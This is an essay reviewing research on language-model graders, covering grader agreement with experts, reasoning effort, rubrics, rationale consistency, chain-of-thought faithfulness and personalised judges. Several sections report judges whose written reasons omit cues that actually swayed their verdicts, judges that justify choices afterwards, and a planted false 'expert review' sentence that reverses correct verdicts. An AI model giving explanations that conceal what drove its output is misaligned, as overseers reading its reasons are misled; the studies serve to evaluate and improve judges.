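Suppose two physicians each make a yes-or-no judgment correctly with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals the physicians' 77.5% agreement rate when q is about 0.87. A perfect grader would therefore match any one physician only about 87% of the time, and a grader that matched physicians 77.5% of the time would be as accurate as one physician. Real physicians' errors are not independent, and some cases may have no single right answer. Still, the example shows that a grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other if it is more reliable than the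 individual experts.

A model grader can reach a higher score when several experts have settled the labels together, but that score is easy to misread when compared with human performance. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians judged a reply to each, and a group that included physicians resolved their disagreements. The best model grader scored 0.851 against the final labels, and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898. The physicians' scores are somewhat inflated because their own verdicts went into the labels, but they suggest that the grader was roughly as good as a physician. The physicians scored only 0.756 against each other, and comparing the grader's score with that figure would make the grader look superhuman.

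*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing a reasoning model with individual physicians. The physicians averaged a macro F1 of 0.625 when each was measured against the combined ratings of the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601, better than one of the physicians and slightly worse than another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets an even lower standard. It accepts a grader that reaches the lower quartile of three senior physicians' scores, so a grader can pass while agreeing with the reference less well than two of them.

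More time would not necessarily have made HealthBench's physicians agree. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians thus seem to have disagreed mainly when they had to guess at missing facts about the patient, which longer reflection can't supply. But this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, which Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure because no physician had judged the same case twice.

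The limit also depends on which model's answers the experts grade. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians who graded the same replies to Chinese medical cases. Agreement was very low in about 6% of cases for the three models on which the groups agreed best, but in over 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A grader validated on one model's answers may therefore be much less reliable on another's, which matters in training because the policy's answers keep changing.

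In *BenGER* (2026), a model judge's scores for solutions to German law problems differed from the human reviewers' average by only 0.01 points. But the reviewers typically differed by about 24 points on the same solution, and an average can hide errors in both directions. On a stricter test of whether a judge can replace a human reviewer, with a single expert's grades as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by models, which are the only kind a policy in training produces.

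### Changing how much the grader reasons

If simulated deliberation improves verdicts, the same model should match experts better when it reasons for longer. Hisada and colleagues tested this on 997 medical judgments while choosing a grader for their benchmark. Grayzel (2026) tested it in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using Olympiad solutions that experts had graded from 0 to 7. Grayzel gave the judge a reference solution and counted how often it agreed with the expert on whether a proof deserved at least 6.

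| Grader | Labels | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Physicians, macro F1 | 0.851 (none) | 0.825 (medium) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Physicians, macro F1 | 0.824 (none) | 0.820 (low) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Physicians, macro F1 | 0.846 (low) | 0.847 (default) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proof graders, agreement | 84.0% (default) | 84.0% (high) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proof graders, agreement | 72% (minimal) | 84% (highest) |

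Only GPT-OSS-120B clearly benefited from more reasoning effort. At minimal effort, it did little better than a grader that failed every proof, which would have scored about 69% on that sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote over four times as much reasoning at its high setting, which quadrupled the cost. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out.

Qwen got slightly worse when it reasoned, and it also became stricter. All the graders gave lower scores than the physicians did, and reasoning roughly doubled the gap between Qwen's scores and the physicians'. A model that thinks for longer may mark criteria as unmet for trivial reasons, or it may detect omissions that the physicians missed. Hisada's team had planned for each reviewer to spend 15 minutes on a case, including time to check the wording of about 13 criteria. Deciding between these explanations would require giving the disputed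 cases to physicians with much more time.

Even graders that write no reasoning can do well. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which output only a probability for each permitted verdict. On HealthBench, these matched the physicians' majority verdict 77.1% and 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.4%, 76.4% and 79.6% for three language models that reason first. Over nine sets of human labels, each decision model did significantly worse than a language model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and raising the language models' effort didn't change the overall result. Graders that only predict the verdict therefore did about as well as graders that might be simulating deliberation.

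The two kinds of judge also made the same mistakes. When one decision model was most confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same verdict as that model 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Either the reasoning did not remove a bias that both kinds of judge share, or some of the labels are wrong.

These results differ from those on standard tests for model judges. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on benchmarks such as JudgeBench and finds significant gains from reasoning, especially on questions that require it. But the verdicts in those benchmarks are not known to come from experts who took a long time to reach them.

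No study appears to have varied how long a judge model reasons and compared its grades with labels that took experts hours to produce. Hisada's physicians had only minutes to make their judgments, and Grayzel doesn't report how long the proof graders took. PaperBench has suitable labels, but its team tested each reasoning model at only one level of effort. Running o3-mini at several levels on the same rubric leaves would be an easy first step.

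### What the criteria contribute

Extra reasoning may add so little partly because the judge is given much of the reasoning in advance. Lin (2026) investigated this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using exam questions from Taiwan. Six model judges graded the same answers with a full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Lin measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than between judges.

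| What the judges had | Share due to the answers |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

In Lin's experiment, removing the criteria from the judges' rubric made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised the average score by 7% of full marks. More effort changed the average score by less than 1% of full marks when the judges had the full rubric, but without the official answer, a judge at low effort gave scores further than at high effort from those the judges had agreed on with the full rubric. No person graded these answers, so the experiment measures the judges' consistency with each other but not their accuracy.

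The finding fits the other evidence, though. In PaperBench, the judges did best on leaves about results, which state the result that the output should match. Grayzel's cheap judges did as well as expensive ones when they had a reference proof. Grayzel cites other researchers who withheld the reference and found cheap judges about 10 percentage points less accurate. Without a reference answer, the judge has to solve the problem before grading a solution, and long reasoning helps with that.

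Grading criteria seem to matter more when there is no official answer, but only where they settle how to score a response. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essays. All 29 agreed where the rules prescribed how to score. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to judgment, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the majority's. Rewording a rubric does not necessarily help. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without consulting human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

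Splitting a judgment into parts can also introduce errors that no grader can fix. In one HealthBench conversation, a mother with postnatal depression asks how to time her antidepressant so that she feels less groggy. Hisada and colleagues found that the rubric, which combined several physicians' criteria, subtracted 10 points for recommending a split or skipped dose without consulting a psychiatrist, but added 7 for suggesting the same thing. A grader could match the physicians on both criteria and still produce a meaningless total. A rubric can also miss a dangerous error entirely. *When Rubrics Fail* reports that model graders agree with each other far more on criteria written for a particular question than on general ones, but those specific criteria cover only the errors that their writers anticipated.

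Agreement on single criteria is therefore weak evidence that a model could reach an expert's overall verdict by itself. Starace's team ran a small test of this by cutting PaperBench's rubric trees short, so that the judge had to score whole branches between 0 and 1. Cutting at the third level reduced the cost tenfold, and one attempt's total score stayed close to its full-tree score, but other results were unsatisfactory. The team also tried having models such as o1 write the rubrics. They explained the papers well but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, so people still had to decide what counted as a successful replication.

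## Whether a judge's reasons match the reasons experts give

All three judges of the Everest answers preferred B, but only one had noticed the wrong temperature. To detect such differences, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group, Fudan University and Tsinghua University compared the reasons judges write with the reasons human experts had written about the same pairs of answers (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, 2026).

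The paper uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means a worse problem, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The experiments test for poor reasons, not for intent to deceive.

### Splitting and matching the reasons

The expert reasons come from HelpSteer3, the collection of human preferences that Qin and colleagues also used. Its annotators explained their choices in free-form comments, and the published examples pool three evaluators' comments on each pair. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to split these comments into single points. They told it to keep only specific criticisms that the text of the answers supports, merge duplicates, and drop praise, vague remarks and conflicting statements. The team kept 1,000 cases with three to seven points each and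 an average of 4.4. They checked 93 cases by hand and found that the points reflected the original comments.

The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists, a procedure the team calls MetaJudge. It gives each pairing of a human reason i with a judge's reason j a score s(i, j) between 0 and 1. A judge that complains of "a logical error" without locating it gets 0, and one that identifies the same fault as the expert, with the same evidence, gets 1. Each reason can be used in only one match, so a single broad complaint can't count as several specific ones. If S is the highest total score that any such matching achieves, and m is the number of human reasons, then

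rationale consistency = the average of S / m over all cases.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offered four slogans with hashtags, and answer B offered three labelled options. The experts preferred B. They criticized A for never naming the product, using hashtags that don't suit an advertisement, and exceeding 100 characters, and they criticized B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance.

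OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's reasons included the missing name, the excess length and B's omission, which matched three of the experts' four points and gave it a score of 0.75. o3-mini's reasons were B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters". It did not check the length of either answer, matched none of the experts' points and scored 0.

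The team tested 19 models, and the best reached only about 0.4. Across all cases, o3-mini chose the experts' preferred answer about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The scores depended little on which model did the matching. The ranking of judges also stayed similar (a correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from different annotators.

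### What training on verdicts did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 judges with GRPO, using either the usual reward for a correct verdict or a hybrid reward,

R = R_outcome × R_rationale.

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, so the judge gets no reward for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. R_rationale is the average precision, which also depends on the order of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches a human one, the program calculates the share of matches in the judge's list up to and including that reason. It then adds up these shares and divides by m. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, second and fourth, R_rationale is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69. If they come third, fourth and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36.

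| | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that only praise one answer | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons worse. The judge increasingly praised the winner without comparing it with the loser, which suggests that it often chose first and justified the choice afterwards. It also commented on style more often. Both judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, so the one that stopped checking evidence lost almost no reward.

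The recovery in the last column is partly an effect of the method. GPT-5 had removed all praise from the experts' comments, so a judge rewarded for matching the remaining criticism would stop praising answers even if it compared them no more carefully. The improvement also hardly carried over to creative writing, where rationale consistency ended only 0.01 above its starting point, so some of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to criticize.

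But the hybrid reward also improved verdicts on tests unrelated to those annotators. On JudgeBench, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% with the hybrid reward and 70.0% with the outcome reward. The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively. Gains on RM-Bench were between two and three points. There would be little reason to expect these gains if the hybrid reward had only taught the judges to imitate the annotators' comments.

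The team also trained a policy with each version of the larger judge and tested the policies on Arena Hard, a benchmark on which another model judges the answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% after training with the hybrid one. On difficult general requests, the policy trained with the outcome-only judge scored 19.1% and the one trained with the hybrid judge scored 21.2%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the creative-writing gain to the hidden constraints in these requests, such as word limits and required elements. A judge that checks for specific faults will detect answers that break these constraints.

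### How good a target the experts' reasons are

People don't always know why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, demonstrated this with 50 online participants who compared pairs of chatbot answers, as annotators do. After some of the choices, Wu asked participants to justify their selection but showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

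Wu relates this to an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. People's choices can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human ratings of harmful content, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

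An expert's written reasons may therefore be a poor record of what caused the choice, but they can still be good reasons. Anyone can check whether answer A names the product, even if something else first put the expert off it. The splitting step keeps only specific criticisms, so the lists consist mostly of points that an expert could defend on reflection, and a considered verdict should rest on such points. Rationale consistency is thus better understood as agreement with the reasons experts endorse than with the causes of their choices.

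The experts' points can still be debatable. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags are counted, and the user's "count limit 100" might have meant words. The fourth point is a fault in B, the answer the experts preferred. A judge gets credit for noticing it, but the list doesn't record how the experts weighed it against A's faults. The measure also gives every point equal weight. If an expert objects to the boiling point, cooking times and padding in the Everest answer A, a judge that mentions only the padding would score one third, the same as a judge that mentions only the boiling point.

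A judge can also have a sound reason that the list lacks. In another of the paper's examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One answer says that the user may be thinking of Geoffrey Howe. GPT-5, acting as the judge, objected that this answer ignores Douglas Hurd, a minister with the surname the user gave. An evaluator had also pointed out Hurd's real first name, but the splitting step discarded the remark as extraneous, so GPT-5's objection matched nothing. This did not lower the test score, which depends only on how many of the human reasons the judge found. During training, however, an unmatched reason lowers the reward for every match below it, so the judge learns to leave out good objections that the experts missed or to put them last.

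All this makes 0.4 hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues don't report how well two experts' reasons match, and if experts typically shared only half of their points, 0.4 would be close to human performance. The comparisons between judges are more informative because o3 and o3-mini were scored against the same lists, as was the judge before and after training.

### Whether the reasoning causes the verdict

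A judge could list the experts' reasons and still have reached its verdict in some other way. When Wang and colleagues tried rewarding the reasons alone, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what actually led to the answer. They test this mainly by planting a cue that should not matter, or by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

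In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to the prompts for multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their private thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. A developer who reads only a judge's closing explanation may therefore miss an influence that appears in its longer reasoning.

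Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, planted cues in the prompts of six model judges, labelling one answer as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapping the labels. On factual questions, the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing moved by 71 points, also without acknowledgment. Two open-weight judges mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but almost never on creative writing. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), found no acknowledgments at all.

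In Marioriyad and colleagues' format, however, the judge names the winner and then gives a short reason, so the reason cannot affect the choice. A judge that reasons first might do better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared different orders of reasoning and verdict, using five small judges and pairs of nearly equivalent summaries with false labels. When they revealed the true labels, judges that had given an immediate verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Asking the judges to think through four criteria first made little difference. Making them write notes that quoted the text, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, cut the rate to between 5% and 22%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the judges often chose "tie" under this procedure. Still, the result suggests that writing reasons first matters less than having to base the verdict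 on them.

Stronger judges can reason correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that can run code and query databases to check an AI agent's work. The team added one false sentence to the prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had previously got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but still failed the agent. A panel of models classified the errors of two Claude judges and found that in 67% to 75% of cases, the judge had stated the right conclusion before giving the opposite verdict. Both judges were more likely to be misled when they investigated for longer.

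Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the false notes sometimes led the judge to correct a real mistake. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to disregard earlier reviews, the notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but they also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. A careful overseer would give an expert's opinion some weight, but wouldn't report missing rows after counting all 200.

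### Cutting the chain short

Altering the reasoning is a more direct test. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing the whole chain with three dots or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the chain probably had little effect on it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the chain off after each token and made the model answer at once. If p(k) is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer after k of the chain's T tokens, their measure is

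CIR = [D(p(1), p(T)) + … + D(p(T), p(T))] / T,

where D measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A CIR near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. On the puzzles where the reasoning no longer affected the answer, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. CIR rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 points. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, and from which another model could work out the answer, raised both qualities without reducing accuracy. This remedy resembles the one for judges. The model was small and was solving puzzles rather than judging answers, but reasoning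 judges such as RM-R1 learn from the same kind of reward. If a judge can guess most labels without reasoning, rewarding only correct labels does little to make its judgments depend on the reasoning it writes.

However, some evidence indicates that written reasoning affects the verdicts of many weaker judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that most judges become less consistent when told to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, although a few of the strongest stay stable or improve slightly on hard cases.

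Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that the tests with planted hints are too harsh. A short text cannot mention everything that influenced a large network, so leaving something out may make an explanation incomplete without making it false. They separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let z be the chain a model writes without the hint, z′ the chain it writes with it, and P the probability of the hinted answer. Then

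direct effect = P(question with hint, z) − P(question, z)

indirect effect = P(question, z′) − P(question, z).

The indirect effect measures the new chain's influence on the answer when the hint itself is removed. For three small models and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, it was clearly above zero on every task, even though none of the chains mentioned the professor. The reasoning was therefore not idle, since the chains carried part of the hint's influence. This result is less helpful for learning the judge's real reasons, because a chain can push the model towards the professor's answer with arguments that the model would never have written without the hint.

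### Predicting the verdict and the reasons separately

If v(z) doesn't depend on z, the judge predicts a verdict and, separately, an explanation that an expert might write. Wang and colleagues even trained their judge with a prompt to "predict" which answer the experts will favour. Their hybrid reward allows this because it multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, and both can be right even if the reasons didn't lead to the verdict. The better results on JudgeBench suggest that learning to find faults also helped the judge pick the winner. However, the extra feedback could have improved its first impressions instead, just as training the fast mode of the Fast-Slow judge improved its slow mode.

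A judge's verdict can also follow appearances even when its network contains evidence against them. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 judges that gave verdicts without writing any reasoning, on a test where the worse answer looks better. The verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity matched the labels 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Writing a chain of thought may or may not lead a judge to use that evidence.

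Wang and colleagues did not test whether altering their judge's reasoning changed its verdicts. In the advertising case, for example, they could have edited the reasoning to say that A names the product and stays within the limit, then measured how much the preference for B weakened. A judge that scored well on rationale consistency and also passed this test would be much more credible as a simulation of an expert than any judge described so far.

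People might not always pass such a test either. Wu cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that conscious reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If Haidt is right, a judge that decides first and explains later may imitate people's usual way of judging reasonably well, but it would be a poor substitute for careful deliberation, which can change the conclusion.

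The difference matters once a policy trains on the scores. If a judge criticises a wrong figure but lowers the score because the answer is long, the policy will learn to write shorter answers, while anyone who reads the judge's reasons will believe it is rewarding accuracy.

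## Reasoning judges where people disagree

Whether a post is hateful or a car should swerve depends partly on who is judging, unlike the temperature at which water boils on Everest. If people still disagree after careful thought, a model acting as judge has no single considered verdict to simulate. It can instead simulate one particular person's verdict or the spread of verdicts across a group.

### Predicting the share who say yes

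In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models estimate the spread of human annotators' answers. They gave a model a case and the guidelines the annotators had followed, and asked what share of annotators would answer yes to a question such as whether a post is hate speech.

If p is the true share, the variance of the human labels is p(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees and peaks at 0.25 when people split evenly. The model's prediction p̂ likewise has variance p̂(1 − p̂). The team's first measure is the correlation between the two variances over all cases, which is high if the model predicts more disagreement in the cases where people disagree more. The second is the average distance |p − p̂|, where lower is better. An invented example with three posts shows why both measures are necessary.

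| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Correlation of variances | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Model 1 predicts exactly how divided people are about each post but predicts the wrong majority on two of them. Model 2's predictions are much closer to the true shares, but it wrongly ranks post 3 as the most divisive.

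Ni's team used five datasets. One contains posts labeled for hate speech, three contain posts labeled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and the fifth contains preferences between chatbot answers. From each dataset they took 1,000 random cases and 200 "split" cases, in which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. They compared ordinary chat models that answered at once, the same models told to reason step by step first, and models trained to reason at length on problems with one right answer. They tested each of these three at five model sizes (8 to 671 billion parameters), with and without worked examples in the prompt, and with two ways of obtaining the share, for a total of 60 set-ups.

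The share was estimated either by asking the model for it directly or by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Asking directly came closer to the true share in 98% of comparisons on the split cases. This is evidence against the suggestion by DeepSeek's researchers that many sampled judgments can stand in for many perspectives. But each of the ten prompts asked what the majority would say, so the samples were likely to agree. A fairer test would be to have the model answer as a different annotator each time.

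The averages below are distances from the true share on the split cases, for models that stated the share directly and saw no worked examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary model, answers at once | Ordinary model, reasons first | Model trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
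| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Across 50 matched comparisons on the split cases, the models trained to reason came closer than their ordinary counterparts only 18% of the time, but step-by-step prompting improved the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons. In the table, the models trained to reason mostly did better than ordinary models that didn't reason at all, but worse than ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. With worked examples in the prompt, the models trained to reason came last on four of the five datasets.

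The team also made the models think for longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with the word "Wait". On the split cases, doing this once helped in 60% of comparisons and doing it twice helped in 57.5%, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### Why the reasoning models did worse

To find an explanation, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's output covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For example, R1 did not count posts mocking "the left" as attacks on a protected group, but V3's output included the argument that people on the left might find them offensive. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics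 and programming makes a model focus on the least debatable parts of a prompt.

Part of the gap may reflect how one-sided the models' predictions are. When R1 and V3 disagreed, V3 usually predicted the more even split, which helps on the split cases because their true shares all lie between a third and two thirds. A program that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.17 on these cases, less than every average error in the table, even though it couldn't identify which cases are contentious. On the random cases, where most annotators often agree, the models trained to reason came closer to the true share in 62% of comparisons. On the correlation of variances, where a constant guess can't score well, they were ahead in 40%, which was not a significant difference. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these models make more one-sided predictions than that they understand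 disagreement less well.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Only the largest, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The other four were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output, and the imitation might have caused their poor results. All five came from DeepSeek, and unlike RM-R1, none was trained to judge human preferences.

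The true shares are rough as well, because some cases had only four annotators. If the public is evenly divided on a post, the share among five randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.22, about as large as the distances in the table. This noise affects every model, so it doesn't undermine the comparisons, but it makes the distances themselves hard to interpret.

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used much larger panels, with 100 annotators for each case. Most of the questions were about whether one sentence follows from another. The team recorded the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each answer before and after writing a chain of thought. Reasoning moved these probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each answer in 19 of 21 comparisons, so long reasoning doesn't always erase information about disagreement.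 However, a model trained to reason before answering may give poor probabilities when it has to answer first, which would make the improvement look larger.

Each model then read chains that other models had written. On one of the three datasets, the choice of chain explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human shares. The choice of model reading the chain explained 83% of the variation in distance. So the written reasoning determined which answer ranked first, while the weight given to the other answers depended mostly on what the model had already learned. If this holds for judges, an overseer could read a judge's whole deliberation and still not learn why the judge predicts that 40% of people will disagree.

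### Having the person do some of the reflecting

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a separate judge for each person. Their method starts with a conversation in which the person names a value, such as respect, looks at a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour, and says what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. The person replies, and may revise their definition of the value and comment on the examples again.

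Next, the model looks for the example it is least sure how to classify, the one where its probabilities for the two labels are closest. The person explains how to judge that example, and the explanation is added to the conversation. The judge's prompt for each new case includes the whole conversation. The judge, GPT-3.5 in these experiments, gives its label without writing any reasoning, so it predicts a verdict from deliberation that the person actually carried out.

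In the first study, 21 people decided whether an agent behaved respectfully while gathering apples on a small grid with other agents' orchards nearby. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven criteria. In the second study, nine people chose whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The comparison judge saw examples selected in the same way, with the person's explanations, but no reflective dialogue. Blair's team also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels per person, either separately for each person or on everyone's labels together.

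| Judge | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing scores 50%. The dialogue added 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The second study had nine people, so its gain was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

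The lower half of the table shows that pooling people's labels worked better where they agreed more. People agreed less about respect than about the car dilemmas, and the network trained on everybody's labels did no better than chance at predicting individual verdicts on respect, despite having 21 times as much data as each personal network. On the car dilemmas, the pooled network did almost as well as the personal ones, and both kinds easily beat the judge with the dialogue. But that judge needed only six examples, while the networks used 30 labels per person.

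The true verdicts in both studies were labels that participants gave immediately after the dialogue. They labelled 50 scenarios in about 14 minutes in the first study and 12 minutes in the second, or roughly 15 seconds per scenario. These are fast judgments by the measure of Evans and colleagues, though participants had just spent about 15 minutes working out what they thought. The judge was therefore approximating people who applied a standard they had reflected on, without reflecting on each scenario.

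Ni's models had to simulate how a varied group would respond. This needs no new work from people and can cover millions of cases, but nothing ties the simulated reflection to what any real person thought. The targets were also ordinary annotations, so a model that correctly simulated people changing their minds would have lost points. Blair's participants supplied their own reasons, which the model only had to extend, but this takes each person a quarter of an hour and the model still gets about a third of the verdicts wrong. Neither study compared its judge's verdicts with those people had reached after thinking at length about the case itself.

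### Whether the dialogue finds a view or shapes it

Blair's team starts from the view, well supported in psychology, that people facing an unfamiliar question often construct a preference on the spot instead of recalling one. If that is right, participants had no settled definition of respectful apple-picking before the dialogue, which helped them form one. The judge may have done better partly because its input included that dialogue.

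The interviews after the first study fit this account. Participants typically began with simple rules about space and added considerations as examples challenged those rules. The researchers name five people who reconsidered or revised their definition because of the model's suggestions, and one who kept the original. Seven of the 21 participants repeated the first stage, compared with one of the nine in the study of car dilemmas, perhaps because people came to that study with firmer views.

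This makes the 9-point gain harder to interpret. Both judges had to match labels collected after the dialogue, but only one had read any exchange in which a suggestion changed someone's definition. That judge would have had the same advantage if the suggestion had been bad.

One defence of the method is that the model only offered alternatives, and participants had to say whether each one mattered to them. A person thinking something over might also ask a friend, and the resulting opinion would still be their own. But Wu's participants readily defended answers they had not chosen, and someone who accepts a plausible suggestion may likewise soon regard it as a long-held view. If thousands of people reflect with the same model, the suggestions it makes most often could make their definitions more alike, which would defeat the purpose of building individual judges.

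*Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a way to make such steering visible. Its conversational agent helps people think through decisions and would normally redirect them to a neglected aspect without telling them. The modified version first describes the pattern it has detected, asks the person what the pattern means, and lets them choose where to go next. The record then shows which turns in the conversation the person chose.

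Researchers could also measure the influence directly by randomly assigning people to dialogues that make different suggestions, checking whether their verdicts diverge, and asking again a month later. If the verdicts had converged by then, the influence would have been temporary. If the groups still disagreed, there might be no single considered verdict even for one person, because the result would depend on who had helped them think.

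### Newer judges for individuals

The newer reasoning judges for individuals are more capable, but their tests are no closer to a considered verdict. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained a judge at Alibaba that reads some of a user's past choices, describes the user, writes a weighted rubric to suit, and scores new answers with it. The training reward was

R = 0.5 × (criteria score) + 1.0 × (1 if the verdict matches the user's choice, otherwise 0).

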